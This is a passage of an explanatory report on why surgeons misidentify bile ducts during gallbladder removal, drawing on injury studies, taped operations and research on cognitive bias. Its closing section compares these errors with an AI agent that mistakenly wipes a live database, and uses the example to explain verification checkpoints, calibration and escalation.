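# Surgical misidentification errors and what they teach AI systems that must verify their own perception

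## What happens when a surgeon misidentifies anatomy?

Surgical misidentification means mistaking one structure, side or patient for another and acting on the mistake. Surgeons have studied it most closely in laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the camera-guided removal of the gallbladder through small incisions. The surgeon has to cut the short tube that connects the gallbladder to the bile ducts. The main duct from the liver to the gut runs close beside this tube, and the surgeon must leave it alone. Surgeons occasionally cut the main duct instead, usually without noticing.

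Goldberg and Feldman, in *Lessons Learned from a Medical Malpractice Lawsuit*, describe one such operation on a patient over 50 with gallstones. The surgeon found dense scar tissue and a boggy gallbladder, clipped what looked like a small second duct, and described the surgery as "uneventful". The patient went home the next day and phoned the following morning about dark urine and itching. The surgeon said that some bile had got into the system and would pass. A week later the patient came in with nausea, bright yellow urine, and blood bilirubin (the pigment that builds up when bile cannot drain) several times the normal limit. A scan showed swollen ducts that narrowed abruptly. A gastroenterologist tried to reach the blockage from below with an endoscope but failed because of a "misplaced surgical clip". The patient developed pancreatitis and sepsis before another surgeon operated, found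 the common bile duct cut through, and rebuilt it. The patient recovered fully, and a jury found against the first surgeon.

That surgeon testified to obtaining the critical view of safety, a standard visual check done before any cutting, but it was missing from the operative report. Some experts at the trial criticised this omission and the decision not to X-ray the ducts. Others thought the patient had an atypical duct layout and that the injury was a known complication.

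In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) analysed 252 major injuries using operative notes, X-rays and 22 videotapes. In 75% of cases the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting an injury, and in 22% the operative report recorded nothing unusual. In the most common pattern, which made up 61% of cases, the surgeon cleared the common bile duct of surrounding tissue, mistook it for the cystic duct and deliberately cut through it. All the patients had been referred to a specialist centre with serious injuries, so the percentages may not hold for milder ones.

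### The ducts and the order of the operation

Bile leaves the liver through the right and left hepatic ducts, which join to form the common hepatic duct. The gallbladder, a pouch under the liver that stores bile, connects to this duct through the cystic duct. Below that junction, the main duct is called the common bile duct, and it runs down behind the first part of the small intestine before emptying into it. The common hepatic duct and the common bile duct are one continuous tube, with the cystic duct as a side branch, and nearly all the liver's bile flows through it. People live well without a gallbladder or a cystic duct, but a cut through the main duct either stops bile from reaching the gut or spills it into the abdomen.

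The cystic artery brings blood to the gallbladder and usually crosses the hepatocystic triangle, the space bounded by the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the underside of the liver. Many surgeons still call it "Calot's triangle", though Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* that the historical definition uses the cystic artery as the third side. Fat and fibrous tissue fill the triangle, and inflammation can scar or shrink it, so at the start of an operation the surgeon often cannot see the artery and ducts as separate structures.

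The surgeon inflates the abdomen with gas, inserts a camera and long instruments, and works from a screen. Pulling on the gallbladder opens up the triangle. The surgeon strips away fat and fibrous tissue until the cystic duct and cystic artery are exposed, puts clips on each, and cuts between the clips. The surgeon then detaches the gallbladder from the liver and removes it from the body. An operation note from 1996, quoted in a decision of New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner, reads "cystic duct then artery clipped and divided", after which "Gallbladder was stripped off with minimal bleeding". A note like this records what the surgeon believed, so it would read the same if the surgeon had cut the common bile duct after mistaking it for the cystic duct.

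A surgeon who has freed the wrong duct can still correct the mistake before cutting it. *Near-Miss Hepatic Duct Injury Resulting From Misidentification of Calot's Triangle* describes a 74-year-old woman whose common hepatic duct had stuck to the body of the gallbladder, out of its normal position. The surgeons mistook it for the cystic duct and almost divided it, but then realised what it was and found the true Calot's triangle.

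After a wrong cut, the damage tends to grow. The real cystic duct still connects the gallbladder to the main duct, so to free the gallbladder the surgeon has to cut the main duct again, higher up, and remove the piece in between. By then the surgeon is also working on the wrong side of the duct. Way and colleagues found that 27% of patients with this pattern had an injured right hepatic artery, which supplies much of the liver. Surgeons had often mistaken it for the cystic artery.

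### How often it happens

Brunt, Deziel and colleagues, who wrote a guideline on safe cholecystectomy (gallbladder removal) with five surgical societies, put the rate of major bile duct injury at 0.15 to 0.36% of operations in recent large studies. The rate was 0.1 to 0.2% in the era of open surgery. American surgeons remove between 750,000 and a million gallbladders a year, so a rate of 0.3% means about 2,300 to 3,000 injured patients annually. Injuries were more common in the early years of laparoscopic (camera-guided) surgery. *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* cites a pooled analysis of 307,788 operations in which the injury rate fell from 0.69% in 1994–1999 to 0.22% in 2010–2014.

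Part of the spread comes from real differences between patients and hospitals, and a good deal comes from what researchers count as an injury. *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury* (de'Angelis, Catena and colleagues, 2021) defines a minor injury as a burn or partial cut that a surgeon can usually close with stitches, and a major injury as one that involves lost tissue and needs complex reconstruction. Some researchers also include bile leaks that a drain or temporary tube will resolve.

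Large databases often record later procedures and not the injury itself, so researchers have to infer the injury. In California, one group counted a leak when the patient needed only a single type of drainage procedure within four weeks, and a major injury when the patient needed surgical repair, liver surgery, or repeated or late drainage. By these definitions, 0.5% of 711,454 operations resulted in leaks and 0.22% in major injuries. The Californian injury rate is therefore 0.22% or 0.72%, depending on whether leaks are included.

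Burns, Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*, pooled 31 studies with 6.5 million operations and 18,259 injuries, which works out at about 0.28%. The individual studies behind such averages sit far apart:

| Patients | What counted as an injury | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 572,223 operations | Injury needing reconstruction | 0.09% | Burns and colleagues |
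| California, 711,454 operations | Surgical repair, or repeated or late drainage | 0.22% | de’Angelis and colleagues |
| Sweden, national registry | Injury needing reconstruction | 0.36% | Brunt and colleagues |
| California, same operations | Any of the above, plus leaks | 0.72% | de’Angelis and colleagues |
| Sweden, same registry | Any injury, leaks included | 1.5% | de’Angelis and colleagues |

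The Swedish figure changes fourfold depending on the definition. But the English and Swedish figures also differ fourfold under nominally the same definition, so definitions cannot explain all of the variation. The English researchers excluded patients with a stone in the main duct, which may have removed some harder cases. Brunt and colleagues also warn that American administrative data may miss injuries because of how hospitals code them.

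Injury rates can also vary with the circumstances of the operation. de'Angelis and colleagues give a major injury rate of 0.1% for planned operations and 0.3% for emergencies, although several of the databases they reviewed show no difference. Robotic surgery has so far done worse than ordinary laparoscopy. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) reports injury rates of 0.72% for robotic and 0.23% for laparoscopic surgery among American Medicare patients. Brendan Visser, a Stanford surgeon interviewed in *Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury* (Peregrin, 2025), suspects that surgeons are using the robot for the most complex gallbladders. That can't fully explain the difference, since the rate is also three times higher among low-risk patients (0.47% against 0.15%).

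The injury is rare for any one surgeon. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* quotes an estimate that between a third and a half of surgeons in the United States and British Columbia have caused a major injury, with one or two cases each. That is too many surgeons to blame the problem on a careless few. With so few cases each, hardly any surgeon can learn the pattern from their own failures.

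### What the injury does to the patient

Surgeons recognise roughly a quarter of bile duct injuries during the operation. *Surgical Repair of Bile Duct Injuries Due to Cholecystectomy* (Plahuta, Turk and colleagues, 2025) reports a somewhat higher rate at a Slovenian referral centre, 34% of 47 injuries. Recognition often comes too late to help much. Of the 252 injuries that Way and colleagues studied, surgeons noticed 64 during the operation, and only 15 early enough to limit the harm.

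An open duct leaks bile into the abdomen, where it causes inflammation and infection. When a duct is clipped shut, bile backs up and the patient turns yellow. Later, the ducts scar and narrow, infections recur, and liver damage progresses. *Management of Iatrogenic Bile-Duct Injury After Cholecystectomy, 1995–2025* reports that even "minor" injuries can lead to serious illness, especially when diagnosis or treatment is late.

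The usual repair for a major injury joins a loop of small intestine directly to the bile ducts. *Bile Duct Injuries after Cholecystectomy* (Vincenzi, Mocchegiani and colleagues, 2024) collected the cases of 342 patients. The first treatment failed in 34% of those treated, meaning the patient died or needed another procedure. Surgical repairs failed in 77% of cases at non-specialist hospitals and 32% at specialist ones. Seven patients eventually needed a liver transplant. Most of the cases come from single case reports, which probably over-represent dramatic ones, so the comparison between hospitals is more informative than the absolute rates.

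Estimates of mortality vary as well. *Early versus delayed reconstruction for bile duct injury* gives about 7.2% at one year and 14.5% at five years. Peregrin cites long-term mortality as high as 20.8%, which is 8.8% above what the patients' ages would predict. Brunt and colleagues appear to report the same result as more than "8.8 fold" the expected rate. The smaller increase is more plausible because Burns and colleagues put the increase in mortality at up to threefold.

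### Wrong structure, or wrong side and wrong patient

In all the cases so far, the surgeon had the right patient and the right operation but mistook one tube for another. This kind of perceptual error also happens outside gallbladder surgery. 1News' *surgeon apologises after removing wrong part of mans lung* (2025) describes a man whose surgeon removed the upper lobe of his left lung instead of the lower. A pathologist found no tumour in the specimen, and a CT scan then showed which lobe was missing. The surgeon had believed the removed lobe was the lower one, "having done all standard checks".

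Surgeons also operate on the wrong side, the wrong patient or the wrong level of the spine. Here the surgeon may see perfectly well. A left kidney looks like a left kidney; the trouble is that the diseased one is on the right. Vertebrae resemble their neighbours, so the surgeon has to establish the level by counting. These are errors of identity or of records. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) lists 127 reports of wrong surgery to the American hospital accreditor in one year:

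- 86 at the wrong site, 48 of them on the wrong side
- 12% on the wrong patient
- 11% the wrong procedure
- 9% the wrong implant

No patient died, but 36% of the events caused severe permanent harm. Hospitals report voluntarily, so the counts can't establish a rate or a trend. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* (Bettis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) cites a median estimate of 0.09 wrong-site procedures per 10,000, or about one in 110,000. Major bile duct injury occurs in 15 to 36 of every 10,000 gallbladder removals. That is more than a hundred times the wrong-site estimate, although the denominators differ and wrong-site estimates vary widely.

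The two errors call for different checks. Bettis and colleagues attribute wrong-site surgery to failures of verification and marking, and wrong-patient surgery to failures of identification, often outside the operating room. In such cases, a wristband, consent form or scan usually shows the correct patient or site before the operation starts, so anyone who reads it can catch the mistake. But documents rarely show which tube in a particular patient is the cystic duct. The surgeon has to identify it from the tissue in view, and reading out the patient's name and the planned procedure would not have protected the common bile duct in Goldberg and Feldman's case.

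A surgeon can also work from an incomplete history and misread the anatomy in the same patient. RNZ (2025) reported on a woman whose gallbladder had already been removed. Her surgeon did not know this, assumed from her scans that gallstones had caused her pancreatitis, and listed her for gallbladder removal. Her daughter thought the surgeon should have looked at the records more closely. In another New Zealand case, the Health and Disability Commissioner found that a surgeon had failed to obtain a full medical history and then misread the anatomy during the operation.

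### The same problem in software

Surgery is a useful comparison for AI because skilled surgeons work from an indirect image and take steps they cannot undo. It also has decades of recorded failures, some on videotape.

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions in software or in the physical world to reach a goal. Suppose an office asks an agent to empty the test copy of its customer database, but an earlier step has left the agent connected to the live database, which has the same layout. Mistaking it for the test copy, the agent deletes every record, confirms that the database is empty, and reports success. Each command would have been correct on the test copy.

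The agent's world model, its working picture of the present state, was wrong. An agent may write this picture down or only imply it through its actions. Here the agent made a mistake of identity, since the server's name is on record and the agent could have looked it up. An agent that works from screenshots and clicks the wrong button makes a mistake closer to the surgeon's error of perception.

A verification checkpoint is a fixed point before a consequential action at which the agent must check specified evidence. Here, the agent would read the server's name and match it against the request before deleting anything. Looking at the empty table afterwards would be too late, and the table would look the same in either database.

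Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent reports 95% confidence about which database it has open, it should be wrong about one time in twenty. If it is wrong one time in five, nobody can use the number to decide whether to let it go ahead. When the evidence is missing or contradictory, the agent can escalate by handing the decision to a person or system with more authority or better information, such as the administrator who runs both databases.

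## Why do experienced surgeons see the wrong duct and stay sure of it?

Most surgeons who cut the common bile duct are sure they have the right duct, so they see no reason to stop or call a colleague. *The Psychology and Heuristics of Cholecystectomy-Related Bile Duct Injury* (Hugh, 2008) reviewed the records of 49 patients whose surgeons had cut through or completely blocked a major bile duct. Every surgeon was convinced they had found the cystic duct until the injury came to light.

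None of these surgeons were trainees, and 46 were fully qualified specialists. At least nine had removed more than 200 gallbladders laparoscopically without an injury. Hugh suspects that a clean record leads surgeons to underestimate the risk.

Surgeons who cut the wrong duct believe they have already identified it. Dekker and Hugh (2008), who analyse the same 49 cases in *Laparoscopic bile duct injury*, therefore object that the usual advice to identify every structure before cutting it doesn't address the problem.

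### Perception, judgement or skill

Way and colleagues tried to establish what kind of error lay behind each of their 252 injuries. Surgeons had dictated many of the operative notes before anyone knew of an injury, so the notes preserved what they believed at the time. Way and colleagues compared these beliefs with the videotapes, the X-rays and what other surgeons found during the repair. They then sorted the errors by these criteria:

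| Kind of error | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The surgeon deliberately cut a duct in the belief that it was another one, or injured an unseen duct while believing it to be a safe distance away | 97% of injuries |
| Knowledge or judgement | The surgeon departed from the standard way of doing the operation, or used laparoscopy where it was inappropriate | Contributed to some injuries but was not the primary cause |
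| Skill | The surgeon dissected clumsily, or accidentally cut or burned a duct after identifying it correctly | 3% of injuries |

The 97% covers two different mistakes. Judging by the types of injury, surgeons mistook one duct for another in about 72% of cases. In about a quarter, they damaged a duct hidden under scar tissue or blood, usually the common hepatic duct, because they were working closer to it than they realised. Dekker and Hugh found misidentification in a larger share of their cases, 42 of 49 (86%), but they looked only at ducts that were completely cut or blocked, which excludes most damage to the side of a hidden duct.

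The 22 videotapes are the best evidence that clumsiness did not cause these errors. Each came from a different surgeon, and Way and colleagues judged the technique adequate in all of them. There was little bleeding, and the surgeons separated the layers of tissue cleanly, although in retrospect they had not separated them far enough.

### How the wrong duct comes to look right

Thirteen of the tapes show the most common injury, in which the surgeon cuts the common bile duct instead of the cystic duct. The sequence of events is much the same each time.

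The error begins when the lower end of the gallbladder is stuck to the common bile duct and hides some or all of the cystic duct. When the surgeon pulls on the gallbladder, the common bile duct rises with it and becomes prominent. It then appears to run straight into the base of the gallbladder, where the surgeon expects to see the cystic duct.

The direction of the pull can make this worse. Pulling the gallbladder sideways opens the angle between the cystic duct and the main duct, so they look like two tubes. Pulling it towards the patient's head brings the ducts into line, so they can look like one. In six of the recorded operations, the surgeon pulled mainly towards the head.

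The surgeon starts dissecting slightly too low, beneath the triangle where the cystic duct and artery lie. A bridge of connective tissue joins the gallbladder to the common bile duct and covers the cystic duct. The surgeon mistakes this tissue for the ordinary tissue around a cystic duct and strips it off the common bile duct. The surgeon could separate the gallbladder from the common bile duct along a natural layer between them, but the surgeons on the tapes neither noticed nor opened that layer.

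As the surgeon clears tissue from around the common bile duct, it looks more and more like the cystic duct. It becomes a clean, free tube that moves with the gallbladder, as the surgeon would expect of the real cystic duct, so the careful work seems to keep confirming the identification. As Dekker and Hugh put it, "What is done influences what is seen". The surgeon then clips and cuts the duct.

After the cut, the surgeon separates the gallbladder from the liver, thinking the dangerous part is over. Strands of tissue that get in the way look like scar tissue, and if another duct turns up, it looks like an extra one. Way and colleagues attribute all the later damage to the one early mistake.

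These operations often look easy. The tapes show no extensive inflammation or jammed gallstones that could have masked the anatomy. Surgeons mentioned poor exposure in 29% of their reports on this injury, compared with 60% of reports on damage to the side of the common hepatic duct. Six of the operation notes in Hugh's series describe a thin-walled, mobile gallbladder with no scarring around it. But inflammation does contribute to other injuries. Hugh found signs of it, together with a hidden cystic duct, in 11 cases. In *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025*, a small series from a referral hospital in the Himalayan foothills, 17 of 23 patients had a difficult gallbladder.

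### Filling in what is hidden

Way and colleagues explain the mistake with a drawing called the Kanizsa triangle. It shows three black discs, each with a wedge cut out and the wedges facing one another, along with the broken outline of a triangle. Most people also see a bright white triangle on top of the discs, with edges that run across the blank paper between them. The visual system infers this white triangle, which nobody drew, because discs with aligned gaps usually have something in front of them.

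Psychologists use the word "heuristics" for fast, mostly unconscious mental shortcuts that usually give the right answer. A surgeon looking for the cystic duct sees short stretches of duct between fat, scar tissue and blood. The brain fills in the rest to match the pattern it knows best, the normal arrangement of the ducts, and the surgeon experiences the result as seeing the cystic duct. Because the surgeon isn't aware of guessing, there is no guess to recall and question later.

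The comparison has limits, and Way and colleagues say themselves that the drawing has nothing to do with bile ducts as such. People also still see the white triangle when they know that it isn't there, whereas surgeons can correct a mistaken identification when they see the right evidence, which matters for prevention. On four of the tapes, the surgeon noticed that the upper end of the cut duct was attached to the gallbladder and realised what had happened.

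Laparoscopy also takes information away from surgeons. The picture is flat, the view is from a fixed position, and the surgeon can no longer feel the tissue. Way and colleagues think touch is the greatest loss, because fingers can feel the shape, hardness and edges of a gallbladder through the tissue that covers it, much as people can tell coins apart in a pocket. As evidence, they note that this pattern of injury was relatively uncommon before laparoscopy.

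The history partly fits their view. *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, a review of minimally invasive surgery, reports that injuries rose from under 0.2% of operations to between 0.5 and 1.5% when laparoscopy arrived in the early 1990s. But it also reports that most surgeons had learned the new technique on courses of one to three days and then operated without supervision. The injury rate later fell by about two thirds, although surgeons never got their sense of touch back, so inexperience probably accounts for much of the early rise.

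Hugh rejects the touch explanation. He finds no firm evidence that touch helps surgeons identify ducts, and he considers injuries similar in frequency and type in open and laparoscopic surgery. An experienced surgeon removed part of the right hepatic duct from one of Hugh's patients during open surgery. The surgeon attributed a bile leak to "an accessory duct" and tied that duct off. Doctors discovered the injury fifteen years later, when a scan for an unrelated pain showed that the right side of her liver had wasted away.

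### Explaining away the evidence

The tapes show many signs that the surgeon had the wrong duct. The common bile duct had more lymphatic tissue around it than a cystic duct normally has, and the clips were too short to close it completely. In all 13 recordings of the most common injury, a viewer can follow the duct down behind the first part of the small intestine, where the common bile duct goes. The upper part of the main duct was visible in eight operations. Four of those surgeons recognised it, and Way and colleagues found nothing on the tapes to explain why the other four did not.

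In 88 operations, surgeons noted an extra duct-like structure or a bile leak, and in 55 of these they realized they had injured a duct. In the other 33 they found another explanation, most often that the patient had an "accessory" duct, a small additional duct that needed no further attention. When they noted something else unusual, such as an unexpected blood vessel, they never discovered the injury during the operation (0 of 36 cases).

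Surgeons can always plausibly dismiss an unexpected tube as an accessory duct. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury* (Babel, Sakpal and colleagues, 2009) estimates that up to 25% of people have some anomaly of the bile ducts. In roughly 5 to 8%, a duct from the back of the right liver runs low enough for a surgeon to mistake it for the cystic duct. But surgeons use this explanation too freely. Seven surgeons in Hugh's series blamed abnormal anatomy for the injury, but the repair operation revealed no abnormality in four of these patients. Two surgeons reported a "double cystic duct" that they had probably created by pulling the common bile duct into a tent shape.

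Psychologists have several names for this. Confirmation bias is giving too much weight to evidence that supports a judgement already made and too little to evidence against it. Fixation is holding on to one interpretation while signs accumulate that it is wrong. Plan continuation is continuing with the original plan after the reasons for it have gone. Dekker and Hugh see fixation and plan continuation in the delays that followed the injuries in their series. The surgeon missed the injury during the operation in 70% of cases, and in 57% more than a day passed before anyone recognised it.

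In one of Hugh's cases, a surgeon at a teaching hospital removed the gallbladder of a 49-year-old man and X-rayed the ducts. The dye ran only downwards, because the surgeon had put the dye tube into the common bile duct. He told his assistant that this was "nothing to worry about" and happened all the time. When a little bile leaked during the dissection, he blamed an insignificant accessory duct. The next day the patient had pain and a swollen abdomen, which the surgeon attributed to a sluggish bowel. On the second day a scan showed fluid in the abdomen, which he took for rinsing fluid left from the operation.

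On the third day the patient turned yellow and bile appeared in his drain. The surgeon told a junior colleague that a significant leak was unlikely because he had seen the cystic duct well and put two clips across it. On the fourth day he reopened the abdomen, removed a large quantity of bile, and sewed up the open end of the bile duct, which he mistook for a leak where the gallbladder had been. The patient died 17 days after the first operation.

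Each of these explanations was reasonable by itself, but the surgeon needed a new one for every sign, while a cut bile duct would have explained them all. He also used his original identification to dismiss later evidence. For example, when bile appeared in the drain, he cited his clear view of the cystic duct.

People who had not made the original judgement sometimes did better. Another of Hugh's patients, a woman of 28, wanted an X-ray of her ducts before a second operation, but her surgeon talked her out of it and then tied off the cut end of the main duct, thinking it was the stump of the cystic duct. But independence alone isn't enough. Pathologists examine gallbladders after removal, and in the cases where surgeons had cut out part of the common bile duct, no pathologist independently noticed the extra piece. Seven surgeons discovered the injury when they inspected the gallbladder themselves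 and saw that the attached duct branched.

Improving the view did not reliably correct the mistake either. In 33 of the operations that Way and colleagues studied, the surgeon switched to open surgery because of poor exposure. This restored both touch and depth perception, but only six of these surgeons found the injury. That is some evidence against the idea that touch is the main safeguard, but it is not conclusive, because the series included only patients who were injured. If opening the abdomen had allowed a surgeon to recognise the common bile duct before damaging it, the patient would not have been in the series.

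Dekker and Hugh suggest training surgeons to look for evidence that would refute their identification of the duct. They don't recommend simply making surgeons more willing to change their minds. Operations produce ambiguous signs all the time, and a surgeon who reinterpreted the anatomy at each one would vacillate instead of getting fixated. Someone who did not form the original interpretation can help, but a surgeon who believes the duct is correct has no reason to ask. Way and colleagues cautiously favour teaching specific warning signs, but add that extra training against this kind of error has had disappointing and short-lived effects in other high-risk occupations.

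### The X-rays that surgeons misread

Cholangiography should be a good way to catch a mistaken identification, because it provides evidence independent of the surgeon's view of the tissue. The surgeon threads a thin tube into the supposed cystic duct, injects dye and takes an X-ray. Normally the dye fills the ducts up into the liver as well as the duct down to the gut. If the tube is in the common bile duct, the upper ducts often don't show up on the X-ray.

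Surgeons in Way and colleagues' series took 60 routine cholangiograms, and 43 showed the injury. The surgeon interpreted nine of the 43 correctly (21%), but in two of those nine cases had already cut the duct before the film was developed. In 28 cases, the surgeon overlooked blank upper ducts or a narrowing of the common bile duct where the tube went in. In the other six, the tube was in the right hepatic duct and the surgeon considered the X-ray normal. Surgeons took another 18 cholangiograms because they already suspected an injury, and they found one in 17 (94%).

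The gap is what we would expect from confirmation bias. A surgeon who is sure of the cystic duct may glance at the film to check that the dye reached the gut, and missing upper ducts are easy to overlook because nothing on the film marks them. A surgeon who suspects an injury knows which ducts should be there and looks for them. Even so, the gap doesn't prove that the X-ray works only for surgeons who already doubt themselves.

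But the two groups of X-rays differ in more than whether the surgeon was suspicious. Surgeons usually become suspicious because they have seen something like leaking bile or a second duct. By then the damage may be more extensive and easier to see on film, and a worried surgeon may take more pictures. Way and colleagues also knew about every injury when they reviewed the routine films, which makes subtle signs look more obvious than they were.

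The selection of patients matters even more. If a surgeon reads a routine cholangiogram correctly, takes the tube out of the common bile duct and finds the real cystic duct, the patient has either no injury or a small hole that the surgeon can close on the spot, and is unlikely to be referred elsewhere. Way and colleagues saw mainly the patients for whom this had failed. We therefore can't use their figure of nine in 43 to estimate how often surgeons misread such X-rays in general, and it probably makes surgeons look worse than they are. A fair test would give the same films to surgeons with and without a warning that something might be wrong.

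Even a careful reader can't rely on an X-ray of the bile ducts (cholangiography) to identify every duct. Babel and colleagues consider it good at preventing confusion between the common bile duct and the cystic duct, but poor at revealing a misplaced right hepatic duct, because the result depends on where the tube enters. Determining whether routine use lowers the injury rate requires data on whole populations of patients.

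### Experts who miss what is in plain view

People in laboratory experiments make mistakes similar to that of the four surgeons who had the upper duct on screen and did not notice it. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people concentrating on a task fail to notice something visible but unexpected. In the best-known experiment, viewers count how often a group of people pass a ball, and about half miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) reviewed 14 papers on the effect in medical settings in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*.

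In one of the experiments, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. Radiologists also miss medically significant findings. In another experiment, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules, and 33 failed to report a large breast mass and 15 failed to report swollen lymph nodes.

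Surgeons seem more likely to miss things when their mental workload is high. Researchers showed 73 surgeons and surgical residents a video of an operation with a swab visible near the edge of the picture. The swab was noticed by 16 of the 34 who simply watched, but by only 3 of the 39 who had to count instrument movements. About nine in ten in each group noticed a stitch in the centre.

Visual aids can have a similar drawback. In another study, ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head. Those who saw the outlines of hidden structures on the screen steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed a loose screw in the model, compared with seven of 17 who had an ordinary display.

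Experience offers limited protection. The radiologists' years in practice did not predict who would report the breast mass. Researchers also showed 699 anaesthetists and residents a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head hidden in it. Only 34 reported the head, and senior doctors did no better than junior ones. Hults and colleagues caution that many of the experiments were small or poorly designed to isolate inattentional blindness. For instance, several used two unexpected objects, and a person who has spotted one may start looking for others.

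These experiments explain only part of what happens in a bile duct injury. A surgeon who is clearing the common bile duct is looking straight at it with full attention but misidentifies it. Inattentional blindness better describes how the surgeon afterwards overlooks the extra lymphatic tissue or the open end of the hepatic duct. Even then, the term fits only loosely, because surgeons know that a hepatic duct is close by and ought to be watching for it.

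### How well the explanation holds up

The 97% figure was almost certain to be high because Way and colleagues counted every deliberate cut of a misidentified duct as a misperception. Hardly any surgeon would knowingly cut the common bile duct, so nearly all such injuries had to fall into that category.

Whether an error counts as one of perception or judgement also depends on what the standard operation requires, because Way and colleagues counted a departure from it as an error of judgement. If it requires the surgeon to clear the whole triangle before cutting anything, the incomplete dissections on the tapes would count as errors of judgement. Babel and colleagues describe three injuries to misplaced right ducts, and in two of them the surgeon had not dissected all the way around the neck of the gallbladder and the cystic duct before clipping. Reviewers could be right to call this an error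 of perception, which explains why the duct looked convincing, or an error of method, which explains why the surgeon did not discover the mistake in time.

Way and colleagues conclude that the usual misperception does not amount to negligence, because it arises unconsciously in normal human vision. That is a good argument against punishing a surgeon merely for being fooled, but a less persuasive defence of one who skipped a step that would have exposed the mistake.

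None of these studies include operations that went well. Six of the 13 recorded surgeons pulled the gallbladder towards the patient's head, but nobody knows how many surgeons do the same without harm. If half of all surgeons do, we would expect about six in 13 by chance. Nobody knows how often extra lymphatic tissue and short clips appear in uninjured cases either. Reviewers who know that a duct was injured will naturally find clues to it. To find out whether the clues are useful as warnings, they would need to watch a mixture of injured and uninjured cases without knowing which was which.

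The patients were not typical either. Hugh drew on legal disputes as well as referrals, and both over-represent bad outcomes and late discoveries. In the Himalayan series, which also consists of referrals, surgeons recognised 15 of 23 injuries during the operation (65%), compared with 25% for Way and colleagues. The 65% figure is imprecise because the series has only 23 patients, but it suggests that the share of injuries surgeons notice while operating varies.

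Hugh acknowledges that in most cases he could not establish exactly what had happened during the operation. Operation notes were often sketchy because the surgeon had noticed nothing unusual, and fear of lawsuits kept surgeons from talking. He deduced fixation and confirmation bias from the injury and its aftermath, so his cases illustrate these ideas more than they test them.

Way and colleagues also suggest that one injury in 1,000 operations may be close to the limit of human performance. Hugh cites his own earlier report of 2,000 consecutive operations in one surgical unit, many by trainees, with no bile duct injuries. Zero injuries in 2,000 operations is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. This suggests that a well-trained unit can do better than the roughly 0.28% that large pooled studies report, but it doesn't refute the estimate of one in 1,000.

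The account of the sequence itself still holds. Thirteen surgeons, with adequate technique and often fairly clear anatomy, made the same mistake in nearly the same way. Carelessness would have produced more varied mistakes. It is still unknown how common the sequence is among all bile duct injuries and how much each factor adds to the risk.

### Does a view with depth prevent the mistake?

Robotic surgery partly tests whether the flat picture in ordinary laparoscopy causes misidentification. The surgeon controls the instruments from a console, with a magnified three-dimensional picture that restores depth, though most systems give little or no sense of touch. If the flat picture were a major cause, robotic operations should lead to fewer injuries.

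The largest early comparison, *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, found that robotic patients needed major duct repairs more often, at 0.7% of 25,084 patients within a year against 0.2% of about a million laparoscopic patients. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* found a threefold difference, but it used overlapping Medicare records, so it is not independent confirmation. In that study, even low-risk robotic patients were injured more often than high-risk laparoscopic ones, so sicker patients are unlikely to explain the gap.

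That analysis did not account for the surgeons' experience. According to *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, the data recorded fewer than ten robotic gallbladder removals for 87% of the surgeons. Injuries became less frequent with experience, but a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the laparoscopic injury rate. The Medicare figures may therefore reflect surgeons learning a new machine more than the effect of depth vision.

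Recent studies are more favourable to the robot. The American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026) summarises a study of 23,513 patients in Mayo Clinic hospitals. The injury rate was 0.65% with the robot and 1.02% with laparoscopy, and the researchers adjusted for disease severity and the surgeon's case volume and learning curve. Both rates are high, probably because the study's classification also includes bile leaks. The difference was only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.72 percentage points.

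*Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026), from the surgical newsletter STITCHES, describes an analysis of 32,740 hospital patients with 0.27 injuries per 1,000 robotic operations and 0.79 per 1,000 laparoscopic ones. There were only 20 injuries, and the data leave out any that doctors discovered after the patient went home. Since surgeons often finish the operation without noticing the injury, the data could be missing most injuries. If robotic surgeons were less likely to notice an injury during the operation, robotic surgery would look safer in these data than it is.

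Other evidence suggests no difference. A study of more than 844,000 operations for acute gallbladder disease, covered in OR Manager's *Robotic-assisted cholecystectomy raises complication risk in acute care despite similar injury rates* (2025), found similar injury rates for the two methods. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, cites injury rates of 0.0 to 0.1%, comparable to good laparoscopic results, in more than 4,000 robotic operations by experienced surgeons.

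Depth vision has therefore not consistently reduced injuries, and the surgeon's experience appears to matter at least as much. No one has randomised enough patients to separate the two effects, which would take tens of thousands of operations because the injury is so rare.

A better picture might even make surgeons overconfident. Porter, Jorge and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a white paper by members of an American society of endoscopic surgeons, mention the theory that sharp vision and steady instruments give surgeons a false sense of security. They call the theory anecdotal, but some of the surgical habits they report fit it. In one large database, surgeons X-rayed the ducts in 4.8% of robotic operations and 9.1% of laparoscopic ones. Researchers who reviewed 50 publicly available videos of robotic operations judged that the surgeon had achieved the critical view of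 safety in only four.

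## Did the critical view of safety and bile duct imaging reduce injuries?

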